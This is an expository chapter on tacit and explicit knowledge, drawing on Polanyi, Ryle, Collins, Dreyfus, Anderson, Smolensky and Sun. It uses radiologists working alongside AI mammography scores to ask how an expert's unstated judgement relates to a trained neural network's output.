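# Tacit and explicit knowledge, and combining human judgement with machine learning

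## Tacit knowledge, explicit knowledge and learned models

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in judgement or action but cannot fully state. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, symbols or formulas that another person can use; some writers call it symbolic knowledge. Philosophers have argued about the relation between the two since the 1940s. The relation now also matters in practice in medicine and other skilled work, where experts often judge a case alongside a computer program that also learned from examples and whose output comes without reasons.

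Suppose a radiologist is reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast of a woman who has no symptoms. One patch of tissue looks wrong to her. She checks its edges, shape and density and compares it with the previous X-ray, but finds nothing that would justify calling the woman back. The patch still looks wrong, though she cannot explain why. The hospital's AI program has given the same image a low cancer score, also without an explanation. She must decide whether to order more tests, which could put a healthy woman through a biopsy (the removal of a tissue sample), or risk missing a cancer.

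Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months, beginning in January 2019. One radiologist was studying a small oval spot with sharp edges. It had looked the same for several years, and the patient's history suggested no special risk. Everything she checked pointed to a harmless finding, but she called the patient back anyway because the spot looked "so oval" that she could not ignore it. On another occasion, the department's AI program did not mark a lesion that had worried a radiologist the week before. A colleague examined new images and judged the lesion benign, although nobody had the long-term follow-up that would have confirmed this.

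Neither the radiologist nor the program is a safe default when the two disagree. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected 15 breast cancers that a commercial program had scored below 10% although at least one radiologist had found them suspicious, and 11 that the program had flagged but at least one radiologist had cleared. They chose the cases for the disagreement, so the counts are not error rates. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI now matches or exceeds the performance of human radiologists, which makes it even harder for a doctor to overrule a score based on a feeling. The problem remains of how to combine two judgements when neither comes with reasons that the other side can use.

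### What the terms mean

The word "tacit", in this sense, comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that "we can know more than we can tell", which *Tacit knowledge* (Thornton, 2020) calls a manifesto. Recognising a face is the standard example. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) observes that we can pick out a person we know among a million others but usually cannot tell how we do it. Riding a bicycle is another example, since a cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Examples of explicit knowledge are the fact that Turin is in Italy and a printed recipe that lets a stranger bake the cake.

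Polanyi also noted that medical students studying radiology struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

The word "fully" in the definition matters because most skilled people can state part of what they know. Radiologists have a shared vocabulary for mammograms, BI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology introduced in the early 1990s. It provides standard terms for the features of a lesion and a scale for how suspicious the lesion is. In the lung department that Lebovitz and colleagues visited, doctors measured each nodule against a standard of five millimetres. All of this is explicit knowledge, and the doctors used it while also relying on visual judgement they could not describe. Polanyi held that the two kinds of knowledge are "not sharply divided", because people rely on tacit knowledge to understand and apply even a written rule.

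Thornton points out that tacit knowledge has to be both tacit and knowledge, and that it is hard to satisfy both conditions. A feeling of unease that comes as often with healthy tissue as with cancer is not knowledge, however strong it is. But a suspicion can be informative even if it is wrong most of the time. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* describes 41 lesions that radiologists had rated as suspicious and an AI program had scored low. Eight turned out to be cancer. That is about one in five, far above the rate among women at routine screening, which is below one in a hundred.

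A second pair of terms is older than the first and easily confused with it. In an address to the Aristotelian Society in London, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can memorise and recite them all and still play badly, in which case he knows many facts about chess but not how to play it well. Ryle's book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made the distinction famous, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most philosophers long accepted his view that the two are different kinds of knowledge.

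Knowing how is often tacit, but knowing how and tacit knowledge are not the same. A chess coach knows how to play and can explain a good deal of it, and Ryle thought it always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. In *Tacit Knowing*, Malik (2021) counts some knowledge of facts as tacit too. People were careful at the edge of a cliff long before anyone had formulated a law of gravity. Ryle distinguished knowing a fact from knowing how to do something, whereas the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge depends on whether the person can say what they know. Reading a mammogram is a case of knowing how, and the radiologist can put only part of it into words.

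### How a neural network learns from examples

Here, a model is a function that has been fitted to data and turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction. A neural network is one type of model. Its input is a long list of numbers, which for a mammogram record the brightness of each point. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule (for instance, replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the answer on. What the network does depends on these weights, which can be positive or negative. The last layer produces a single total *z*, which the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts into a value between 0 and 1.

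A computer sets the weights, usually starting from random values. Engineers give it labelled examples, which are images marked "cancer" if a biopsy found one and "no cancer" if none appeared during follow-up. The computer runs each image through the network and compares the output, *p*, with the label. A common measure of the error is −ln *p* if the woman had cancer and −ln(1 − *p*) if she did not. For an image that shows a cancer, an output of 0.20 gives an error of 1.61, while an output of 0.90 gives an error of 0.11.

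The computer then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. One step achieves very little, so the computer repeats the process over a large collection of images, usually many times. Engineers then test the network on images not used in training, because a network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones.

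Nobody has to describe what a cancer looks like during this procedure. The label contains only the answer and the error depends only on the output, so training favours any setting of the weights that gets the answers right, whether or not it corresponds to something radiologists have a word for. The program that van Winkel and colleagues tested was of this type, and one of the network designs behind it was ResNet-34, which has nearly 22 million weights in its standard form. Such a network is unlikely to have a single weight for ragged edges or for specks of calcium. If it responds to ragged edges at all, the response usually depends on many weights together, and each of those weights also affects the response to other things.

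The model's weights are fully recorded, but they are not explicit knowledge in the sense of knowledge that another person can use. Anyone who has the file can print the weights exactly, and another computer can copy them and produce the same predictions. However, a radiologist who read all 22 million numbers would not learn from them which patches to worry about.

### What the score means and what it leaves out

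Such a network outputs a predicted probability. If its outputs are well calibrated, about four in every hundred mammograms given a value of 0.04 will show a cancer. The formula guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether it is well calibrated. If one training image in five showed a cancer, the outputs will be far too high in routine screening, where cancer is much rarer, unless someone corrects for the difference. Commercial programs often report a suspicion score from 0 to 100, which may not be a calibrated probability.

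Someone also has to choose the score above which a clinic acts. Van Winkel and colleagues followed the vendor's advice and treated any score over 10 as suspicious, whereas *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* uses a cut-off of 35 to compare AI with radiologists. With a lower cut-off, a clinic finds more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. People have to decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found, since the training data do not contain the answer.

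The radiologist also cannot tell from a low score why it is low. The patch that troubled her may have lowered the score because it resembled harmless tissue in the training images, or it may have had no effect. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain, in words, pictures or numbers, why a model gave a particular output. An explanation is faithful only if it describes the process that actually produced the output, however plausible it sounds.

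Showing where a model found something is a poor substitute for explaining why it was flagged. The breast imaging program that Lebovitz and colleagues saw in use drew shapes over the areas it had classified as malignant but gave no further information, and one radiologist could not understand why it had marked certain calcifications and left others that looked identical to her. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should build medical AI so that practitioners can understand how it arrives at a recommendation, because they need that understanding to decide intelligently whether to keep or change their own view. The section "Explaining a model's judgement to an expert" covers the available methods and how far they meet this demand.

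### Three separate questions

Discussions of tacit knowledge and machines tend to conflate three questions: whether the expert can state what she knows, whether anyone could state it, and whether a machine could have it without anyone stating it.

Riding a bicycle shows the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge. The cyclist cannot say how she stays upright, but Polanyi used physics to state the rule. To correct a lean at angle *a* while moving at speed *v*, the rider must steer towards the lean in a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. Polanyi added that learning this formula by heart does not teach anyone to ride. An engineer could write the formula into the program of a robot bicycle, or let the robot adjust its own weights by trial and error until it stopped falling over. Both robots might ride equally well, but only the first would contain a statement of the rule.

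Whether experts can state their knowledge varies from person to person and over time. For example, a learner driver can recite the manual, which an experienced driver may have forgotten. It also depends on the quality of their verbal reports, meaning what they say about how they reached a judgement, and these can be confident but wrong. "How well people can report the basis of their judgements" reviews the experiments, and "How rules become skill and skill becomes rules" describes the changes that come with practice.

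It is harder to tell whether anyone could state the knowledge, because a failure to find the words so far does not prove that there are none. Malik borrows from the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg a distinction between a weak sense of "tacit", in which the knower cannot state the knowledge but an observer can, and a strong sense, in which nobody can. Polanyi's own position is unclear. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, accepted that studies of a skilled worker's movements can identify actions the worker could not have named, but maintained that such studies are always incomplete. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, an undated background paper from the London School of Economics, finds both senses in Polanyi's writings and objects that they allow a retreat from one to the other.

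A researcher with a few thousand of the radiologist's past decisions might discover the cue, or piece of observable information, that triggers her unease, even though she has never noticed it. "Why some knowledge stays unspoken" covers the philosophical arguments. "How expert knowledge is put into machines" includes the attempts to extract experts' rules and write them down.

When programming meant writing rules, it seemed unlikely that a machine could have the knowledge without someone stating it. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. According to Piore's *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, Autor held that machines would never completely replace the human capacity for tacit knowledge. Piore considers this conclusion premature. Training on labelled examples removes the need for anyone to write the rule, but a network that gives the same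 answers as a radiologist does not necessarily know what she knows. In a comparison from LSE, a mechanical watch and a quartz watch tell the same time, but taking one apart reveals little about the other. "Whether a neural network knows what an expert knows" discusses what would count as evidence.

The radiologist with the image in front of her faces slightly different questions. She needs to know how often such feelings of hers are right ("When expert intuition is accurate") and whether they add anything to the score ("Testing whether an expert knows something the model does not"). Experts can also add knowledge that isn't tacit. In the study by Lebovitz and colleagues, one radiologist recommended a biopsy of an area that looked fairly harmless, because the patient had just learned from a genetic test that she was at increased risk of breast cancer. The radiologist could state that reason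 in a sentence, but a program that works from the image alone cannot use it.

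## Why some knowledge stays unspoken

The radiologist who called a patient back because a spot looked "so oval" could say little more about why. Polanyi explains such limits on what experts can say in terms of attention, Ryle in terms of the nature of skill, and the sociologist Harry Collins in terms of secrets, bodies and social life. They also disagree about whether somebody else, such as a scientist with the right instruments, could write down what the expert cannot say.

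### Attending from clues to an object

A person hammering a nail watches the nail. She also feels the handle press into her palm, and that feeling guides the next blow, but she does not focus on it. In Polanyi's terms, she has focal awareness of the nail and subsidiary awareness of the feelings in her hand, and she attends *from* the feelings *to* the nail.

In *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, Tsoukas (2002) uses the example of a dentist's probe to separate three aspects of this structure. First, the dentist relies on the pressure against her fingers to attend to the tip of the probe. Second, she stops noticing the pressure itself and seems to feel the cavity directly. Third, the pressure has meaning for her because she learns about the tooth from it.

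Learned knowledge can play the same part as the handle or the probe. Polanyi's radiology students at first have to think about the textbook before thinking about the patient. After enough practice, they stop attending to the textbook knowledge and use it to see the lungs. Ryle similarly compared rules to spectacles, which people look through rather than at.

Polanyi gave two reasons why a skilled person cannot tell all she knows. The first is that she has to attend to a clue directly to describe it, and clues lose their meaning when she does. A pianist who starts thinking about her fingers, for example, plays clumsily or stops altogether. The second is that a skilled act draws on more clues than anyone can list. Experts can turn some of them into maxims, but Polanyi thought the list would never be complete.

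The argument from attention explains only why the pianist cannot describe her fingering while she is playing well. She could describe it the next day from a film of her hands, and a teacher could describe it while watching her play. Charles Lowney, a philosopher writing in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), adds that a clue works differently when someone examines it than when someone relies on it, so any description of it is indirect. That is true, but a description can be useful without doing the job of the thing it describes, as a description of digestion is to doctors. The argument from the number of clues is stronger, but it is a prediction about each skill, because the from-to structure allows a skill to depend on only three clues.

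Polanyi also made a broader claim, that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". One of his examples was a map, which a traveller can use only by finding her own position, finding the route, and matching the route to the streets and buildings around her. A printed guide to map reading would not remove the need for judgement, because she would need it to apply the guide too. Similarly, to predict a planet's position with Newton's laws, an astronomer first has to take readings from instruments, and someone then has to judge whether a gap between the prediction and the next reading matters. Even the explicit five-millimetre standard for lung nodules leaves a doctor to decide where the nodule ends.

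A phone now finds the traveller's position, plots the route and announces each turn, but she still has to recognise the turning. Engineers can therefore shrink the part of a task that depends on tacit judgement. Polanyi's argument sets no limit on how far they can shrink it, except that some judgement remains wherever a person has to apply the result.

### Ryle's regress and the intellectualist reply

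Ryle had used a similar argument in his 1945 address against the view, which he called intellectualist, that doing something intelligently means first considering the right rule and then acting on it.

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers, intelligently, a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act, and people can do it well or badly. A chess player may call to mind a maxim that does not suit the position.
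3. To consider the maxim intelligently, the player must therefore begin by considering a rule about which maxims to consider.
4. That, too, is an act that people can do well or badly, so it requires yet another rule, and so on without end. Nobody could ever make an intelligent move.

People do make intelligent moves, so the supposition is false. Ryle compared the situation to a world where nobody has any money and everybody hopes to borrow some. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives an everyday example. Assembly instructions help only someone who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If using a screwdriver also required instructions, the reader would need further instructions for applying those, and could never begin.

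Ryle's second example, taken from Lewis Carroll, is a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and adds it to the premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More statements of the same kind will not help, because he has to make the inference himself. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make such inferences.

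The usual reply is that the regress argument works only against the view that people must consider a fact to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Carl Ginet with an example from 1975. A woman leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door. She knows that this will open it, and she acts on that knowledge, but she need not think about it. If people can act on facts in this way, the regress never starts, and knowing how could be a kind of knowing that.

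Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. They relied partly on grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows, about some place, that she could find one there. "Knows how to swim" has the same form, so by their argument it should mean that the person knows, about some way of swimming, that she could swim that way.

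An obvious objection is that a beginner can know the relevant fact and still be unable to swim. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells the beginner, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner believes it and now knows the fact, but would sink if thrown into the pool. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner thinks of this way of swimming as what that person is doing, whereas a swimmer thinks of it practically. The fact is the same, but the swimmer knows it under what they call a practical mode of presentation.

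Critics have complained that this phrase only names the problem. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not solve it. John Koethe suspected that the phrase reintroduces knowing how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already execute. On this view, a person thinks of a way of swimming practically if she represents it as a combination of movements, each of which she can make. This is much clearer, but it builds abilities into the knowledge of the fact, and Ryle had said that abilities were what was missing.

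Each side has had to give something up. Ryle's followers can no longer treat the regress as a refutation of every theory that bases skill on facts. Some have revived it in a different form, arguing that people can be clever or stupid about which fact they apply and when, even if they don't apply it on purpose. They also have to accept that being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke, but it annoys him that Susie unconsciously taps on her cigarette packet whenever she smokes. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him, apparently because she is wrong about what annoys him.

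Intellectualists have to accept that memorising a true sentence is not enough, and that a person can know a fact without being able to put it into words that help a listener. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his method and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw". In Stanley's view, the boxer knows a fact and has stated it.

This last concession matters most for tacit knowledge. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the radiologist's skill consists of knowing facts, but she may still be unable to tell a colleague more than "it looks like this". Ryle denied that her skill consists of knowing facts, yet he thought that someone could in principle always state the reasons for her success. Deciding whether knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge therefore doesn't tell us whether experts can put their skill into words.

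### The TEA laser and Collins's three kinds

Collins came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser. TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric", because an electric discharge runs across the gas instead of along it and the gas is at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a working device in 1970, and several British groups were trying to copy it.

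No group built a working laser from written papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Advice from a go-between who had not built one was not enough. The papers left out some mundane details, such as the need to keep the wire between a capacitor and one of the electrodes short. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without realising that it mattered.

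Collins thought of this as something like learning a language. He recalls in the Polanyi Society symposium that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him his paper was about tacit knowledge. He changed the subtitle and published the paper in 1974. Much later he decided he had been lumping together three different things, which he separates in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

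Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken simply because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the listener needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind, and they could have explained it if asked the right question. People can make any one piece of it explicit, but not all of it at once, because there is always something that nobody has thought to mention.

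Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. A cyclist cannot use Polanyi's formula for keeping her balance, because she would fall over before finishing the calculation. Collins imagined cycling on the Moon, where gravity is weak and a bicycle topples so slowly that a rider might have time to follow the formula. The difficulty on Earth therefore comes from human limits, and scientists can describe the skill even if cyclists cannot.

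Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between countries and changes over time. Collins held that nobody can make such knowledge explicit as a set of rules, because what counts as right depends on the context and people keep up with it only by taking part. He did not claim to have proved this, but thought it true "as far as we can foresee".

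Stephen Henry, a physician, applied the scheme to one of his own studies. He and his colleagues had filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then interviewed them as they watched the recordings. Most of their comments were about things they had not noticed at the time, which Henry counts as relational. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice, which he thinks might be somatic. One patient preferred her doctor because he was much kinder than the previous one, a judgement that depends on what people in her society expect of doctors. Henry had nearly finished the study before he read the book, so it was not a test of the scheme. But it suggests that people can easily describe much of what goes unsaid in a clinic once they watch a recording of the visit.

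The radiologist's unease could be of any of these kinds. She may be using a cue that she would mention if a colleague asked the right question. Her visual system may respond to a texture she cannot consciously pick out. Or she may have absorbed from colleagues a sense of how many false alarms are acceptable. Collins and Henry agree that the three feel the same to the person who has them, so she cannot tell by introspection which kind hers is.

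Followers of Polanyi object mainly to Collins's treatment of the body. Lowney complains that Collins puts skilled movement in the same class as the working of a sieve, which sorts stones without skill. A fighter may meet a strike he has never seen with a new and fitting response, and a jazz pianist may find the right next chord. Collins replied that all three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and that the fighter's skill is partly collective, since hitting the opponent with a baseball bat would win the fight but would not be a right move. This answer explains who decides which moves count, but not how the fighter's body finds a new move among the permitted ones, which was Lowney's question.

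They also disagree about machines. Collins held that if engineers can build a machine that performs a skill, they have made the skill explicit. When Lowney pointed out that a machine is only another physical process, Collins answered that no one would build a machine they could not use and interpret. This answer is plausible for a robot bicycle programmed with Polanyi's formula, but much less so for one that learned by adjusting its own weights. Lowney (2026) notes in *The Rise of the Machine* that even programmers have no direct access to what the layers between a network's input and output do.

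Lowney also argues, following Polanyi, that even a steam engine is more than its physics, because we cannot tell from physics alone whether the engine is working or broken. That claim is far more contentious, and the objection to Collins does not depend on it.

Driving is awkward for Collins in another way. Lowney recalls that Collins expected computers never to drive through traffic to a destination, because doing so takes social knowledge. Cars now do this. Perhaps the social part of driving was easier to capture than Collins thought, or perhaps a machine can cope with it although nobody has stated the rules. "Whether a neural network knows what an expert knows" discusses what a machine's success implies.

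### The bread machine

The best-known theory of tacit knowledge in management studies comes from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's 1995 book *The Knowledge-Creating Company*. The book describes how companies "convert" knowledge from one form to another. An apprentice who copies a master picks up the master's tacit knowledge, which remains tacit. Someone who finds a concept or metaphor for a skill turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. People can also combine pieces of explicit knowledge into new explicit knowledge, or absorb explicit knowledge until it becomes tacit.

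Their main example is a bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita began to sell in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, who was known for his bread but could not explain how he kneaded it. Her first loaves failed, but she eventually learned to knead and described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". She was not an engineer and could not write specifications, so she told them to make the propeller move faster or more strongly, and they adjusted the machine. They also went to the hotel and kneaded dough themselves. After a year of trial and error, they added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back while the propeller turned, and the machine made good bread.

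Nonaka and Takeuchi conclude that Tanaka turned the baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas thinks this misreads Polanyi. While Tanaka was kneading, she relied on the feel of the dough to attend to the loaf. When she stopped to think about her movements, she was doing something else, and she could then put into words only the part of the skill that fits into rules. People can show the rest in what they do, but they cannot convert it into explicit knowledge. In his view, practitioners can still usefully talk about their skill. A master can say "look at this" or "compare this with that", which draws the learner's attention to something she had overlooked. Tsoukas takes "twisting stretch" to be a remark of this kind, a reminder of something Tanaka was already doing.

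Each of them is partly right. The phrase seems to have meant little to engineers who had never touched dough, as Tsoukas would expect. But by the end of the year the team had a specification that included ribs and a propeller, and someone who had never kneaded dough could have built the machine from it. The specification was new explicit knowledge, and the team could hardly have produced it without Tanaka's apprenticeship.

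"Conversion" is still a misleading word for what happened. The baker and Tanaka both kept their skills, and the engineers described a different process that did one of the same jobs. Collins also discusses a master baker, and he accepts that machines can take over much of the work. But he thinks someone who belongs to the society that eats the bread still has to judge whether a loaf is good enough.

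### What the expert cannot say and what nobody can write down

Most of the arguments for tacit knowledge support only the claim that experts cannot say what they know, not the stronger claim that nobody could represent it in a formula or a program. Polanyi's point about attention applies to the person who is acting, not to an observer. Only his further claim, that the clues never run out, would rule out a complete formula. Tsoukas also relies mainly on attention, so he has shown that Tanaka could not knead and analyse her kneading at the same time, but not that an engineer with sensors on Tanaka's hands would have missed anything important.

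Ryle's regress supports neither statement. Ryle concludes that having a rule is not the same as applying it well, which would be true even if someone had written down every rule. Stanley and Williamson hold that the skilled person knows a fact, so somebody might be able to state it, but it does not follow that the skilled person can. In Collins's scheme, the knower could state relational knowledge if asked, and scientists could represent somatic knowledge. He goes beyond the weaker statement only for collective knowledge, where he argues that a fixed set of rules would fail, even if outsiders wrote it, because the rules would not change with the society.

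The reverse combination also exists. Henry's patient could say that her doctor was kind, and any listener would understand her, but nobody has a formula that picks out kind doctors.

Neural networks make it unclear what counts as representing knowledge, because their weights are a formal representation but not a rule that a person can follow. A network trained on the radiologist's past decisions might therefore flag the patches that make her uneasy, even if she, her colleagues and the engineers still could not say what those patches have in common.

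## How rules become skill and skill becomes rules

Polanyi's radiology students began with a textbook and eventually learned to see the lungs in X-rays. He described the change as a shift of attention, which leaves open what happened to the textbook rules. The students might still have been following them, only faster, or practice might have replaced them with something else. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed mechanisms for this change and have also studied the reverse, in which a person who can already do something works out a rule for it.

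### Turning facts into procedures

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, by the psychologist John Anderson (1982), describes high-school students learning to write geometry proofs. One student had just read the side-angle-side postulate, which states that two triangles are congruent (identical in shape and size) if two sides and the angle between them in one match the corresponding parts of the other. He talked through the first problem that needed the postulate with long pauses. He recited the wording, found one pair of sides, wondered where the right angles fitted in, and checked the wording again. After four more problems, he looked at a new diagram and named the postulate "right off the top of my head", without reciting it.

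Anderson explains the difference with two forms of knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of facts that a person can retrieve. Procedural knowledge consists of productions, which are rules of the form "IF this condition holds, THEN do that". A beginner stores instructions as facts and uses general-purpose productions, such as one for trying each method on a list, to work out what the facts require. This is slow, because the beginner has to fetch each fact and hold it in working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. With practice, the facts become part of new productions. Anderson calls this knowledge compilation and illustrates it with a telephone number:

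1. At first, a person dials Mary's number, 432-2815, with two general productions. One is "IF the goal is to dial a number, THEN dial its first digit". The other is "IF you have just dialled a digit, THEN dial the one after it". They work for any number, but the person has to keep Mary's number in mind.
2. Composition merges productions that follow one another. The result is "IF the goal is to dial a number, THEN dial its first digit and then its second".
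3. Proceduralization writes the remembered fact into the production, so that the person no longer has to retrieve it: "IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3".
4. Further rounds produce "IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815".

If a task takes *N* productions and each round of composition multiplies their number by a fraction *a*, *Na*ⁿ remain after *n* rounds. When every neighbouring pair merges, *a* is one half, and 16 productions become two after three rounds. The finished production is fast and frees working memory, but it works only for Mary's number.

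Some people can dial a phone number they can no longer recite. Anderson thought they had probably forgotten the number because they stopped using it as a fact, not because compilation had erased it. If he is right, experts can gain skill without losing their explicit knowledge, and those who keep teaching the rules might keep both.

Anderson also argued that people should not turn instructions into productions immediately, because a production controls behaviour directly and a bad one could do a lot of damage. For example, someone might tell a gullible child that whenever she wants something, she can assume it has already happened. If she turned this into a production immediately, she would never try to get anything, whereas storing it as a fact would do little harm because she would soon notice that it is false and disregard it.

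The theory fits the geometry students well, but Anderson claimed that knowledge of a new domain *always* starts out in declarative form. That is hard to believe of toddlers learning to walk, or of most people learning to ride a bicycle.

### Experts without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that adults usually begin learning a skill with rules, but denied that experts still follow them. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus compares a novice to a computer running a program. The instructor picks out features the novice can recognise without skill and gives rules for acting on them. A student driver, for example, changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number.

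An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, although nobody can define what a straining engine sounds like. At the next stage, competence, the driver faces more features and rules than he can handle. He has to choose a goal, such as saving time, so that he knows what to ignore, and he feels responsible for the result. A proficient driver who enters a wet bend too fast senses it at once but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert lifts his foot off the pedal without having to decide. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add a sixth stage, mastery, which not all experts reach.

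The scheme has greatly influenced professional training. The NHS's *Novice-to-Expert scale*, a version for health workers, describes an expert as someone who "no longer relies on rules, guidelines or maxims" and who analyses only when a situation is new or something goes wrong.

Anderson and the Dreyfus brothers agree that experts stop reciting rules. Anderson held that experts still use rules, but in a form they cannot inspect. The brothers thought instead that an expert recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones and that the response comes with the recognition. In their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine*, they described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud at about one per second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers took this to show that his play did not depend on analysis.

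Kaplan's games are evidence against the idea that a master consciously works through rules, though they come from only one player. They are consistent with Anderson's view, because he also expected practised skills to leave working memory free for a second task. The stages also don't explain how a driver learns, over hundreds of wet bends, to lift their foot at the right moment.

### A rule interpreter and an intuitive processor

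The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) suggested how this might happen. His paper *On the proper treatment of connectionism* proposed that people have a conscious rule interpreter, which carries out instructions stated in words, and an intuitive processor, a neural network that handles most perception and practised skill. (Connectionism models the mind with such networks.) Activity in the network's units corresponds to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A rule in ordinary concepts, such as "if the edge is ragged, suspect cancer", can therefore only approximate what the network does. An exact description would have to refer to the finer features, for which people have no words.

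The two processors could both be networks. *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) considers how a network could follow a stated rule. The network might store the rule as a pattern of activity, much as it would any remembered sentence. When part of the pattern occurs, the network fills in the rest, and the completed pattern triggers the action.

On this picture, a beginner who follows a rule is also producing training examples. Each time she applies it, her intuitive processor receives a situation, a response and often a result, and its connections change slightly. Eventually it responds before she can recall the rule. In Anderson's theory, the rule itself becomes part of the skill. On the present account, the intuitive processor learns only from the behaviour the rule produced and its results, so it may pick up patterns that the rule never mentioned.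 For instance, a driver who learned to leave a two-second gap may come to leave more behind a car that keeps drifting in its lane. If someone asks how she judges distance, she may still answer "two seconds", as she was taught, although she no longer follows that rule.

### Finding a rule in one's own skill

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith studied what children do after they have mastered something. In the 1970s, she and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some had a weight hidden in one end. Children of four or five usually managed by feel, shifting each block until it stopped tipping. Many six-year-olds placed every block at its midpoint, and when a weighted one fell off, they said it could not be balanced. Children of eight or nine could again balance both weighted and unweighted blocks.

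The six-year-olds had got worse because they now had a theory that things balance in the middle, and they trusted it more than the feeling in their hands. Karmiloff-Smith called the underlying process representational redescription. In Abrahamsen's summary, in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, a child first builds a procedure that works, then recodes it in a more analytic format although nothing is going wrong, and later recodes the result again. The old versions remain, so she can use whichever suits the task. McClelland, in *Representational Redescription*, describes the outcome as knowledge that the child can reflect on and extend to new problems.

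Karmiloff-Smith did not think the neural networks of the time could do this. She argued that they learned regularities but stopped at mastery. The block experiment supports her claim that success can come before theory, but it does not show how the recoding works. Adults, teachers and ordinary talk about "the middle" may supply part of the theory.

The computer scientist Ron Sun built a program that performs one version of the step. His system, CLARION, has a neural network at the bottom level and a set of explicit rules at the top. It runs in the opposite direction to Anderson's theory, because the skill comes first:

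1. The network chooses an action in the current situation. Its weights then change according to the result, so that actions that lead to reward become more likely.
2. If the action succeeded and no existing rule covers it, the program writes a rule: "IF the situation is exactly this, THEN take this action".
3. As the system continues to act, it counts the successes and failures of the rule, and of slightly broader and narrower versions.
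4. If a broader version does better, it replaces the original. If the rule fails too often, the program narrows or deletes it.

CLARION compares two versions of a rule by estimating the success rate of each as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2) and taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Suppose that "steer left if a mine is close ahead" has worked six times out of eight, and that "steer left if a mine is anywhere ahead" has worked 17 times out of 18. The estimates are 0.70 and 0.90, and log₂(0.90/0.70) is about 0.36, a positive value that favours the broader rule. Adding 1 and 2 to the counts stops a rule that has worked once in one trial from appearing perfect.

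In *A bottom-up model of skill learning*, Sun and colleagues compared CLARION with people who steered a simulated vessel through a minefield and reported that the two matched in several respects. Killian and Sun have since extended the approach to large language models in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*.

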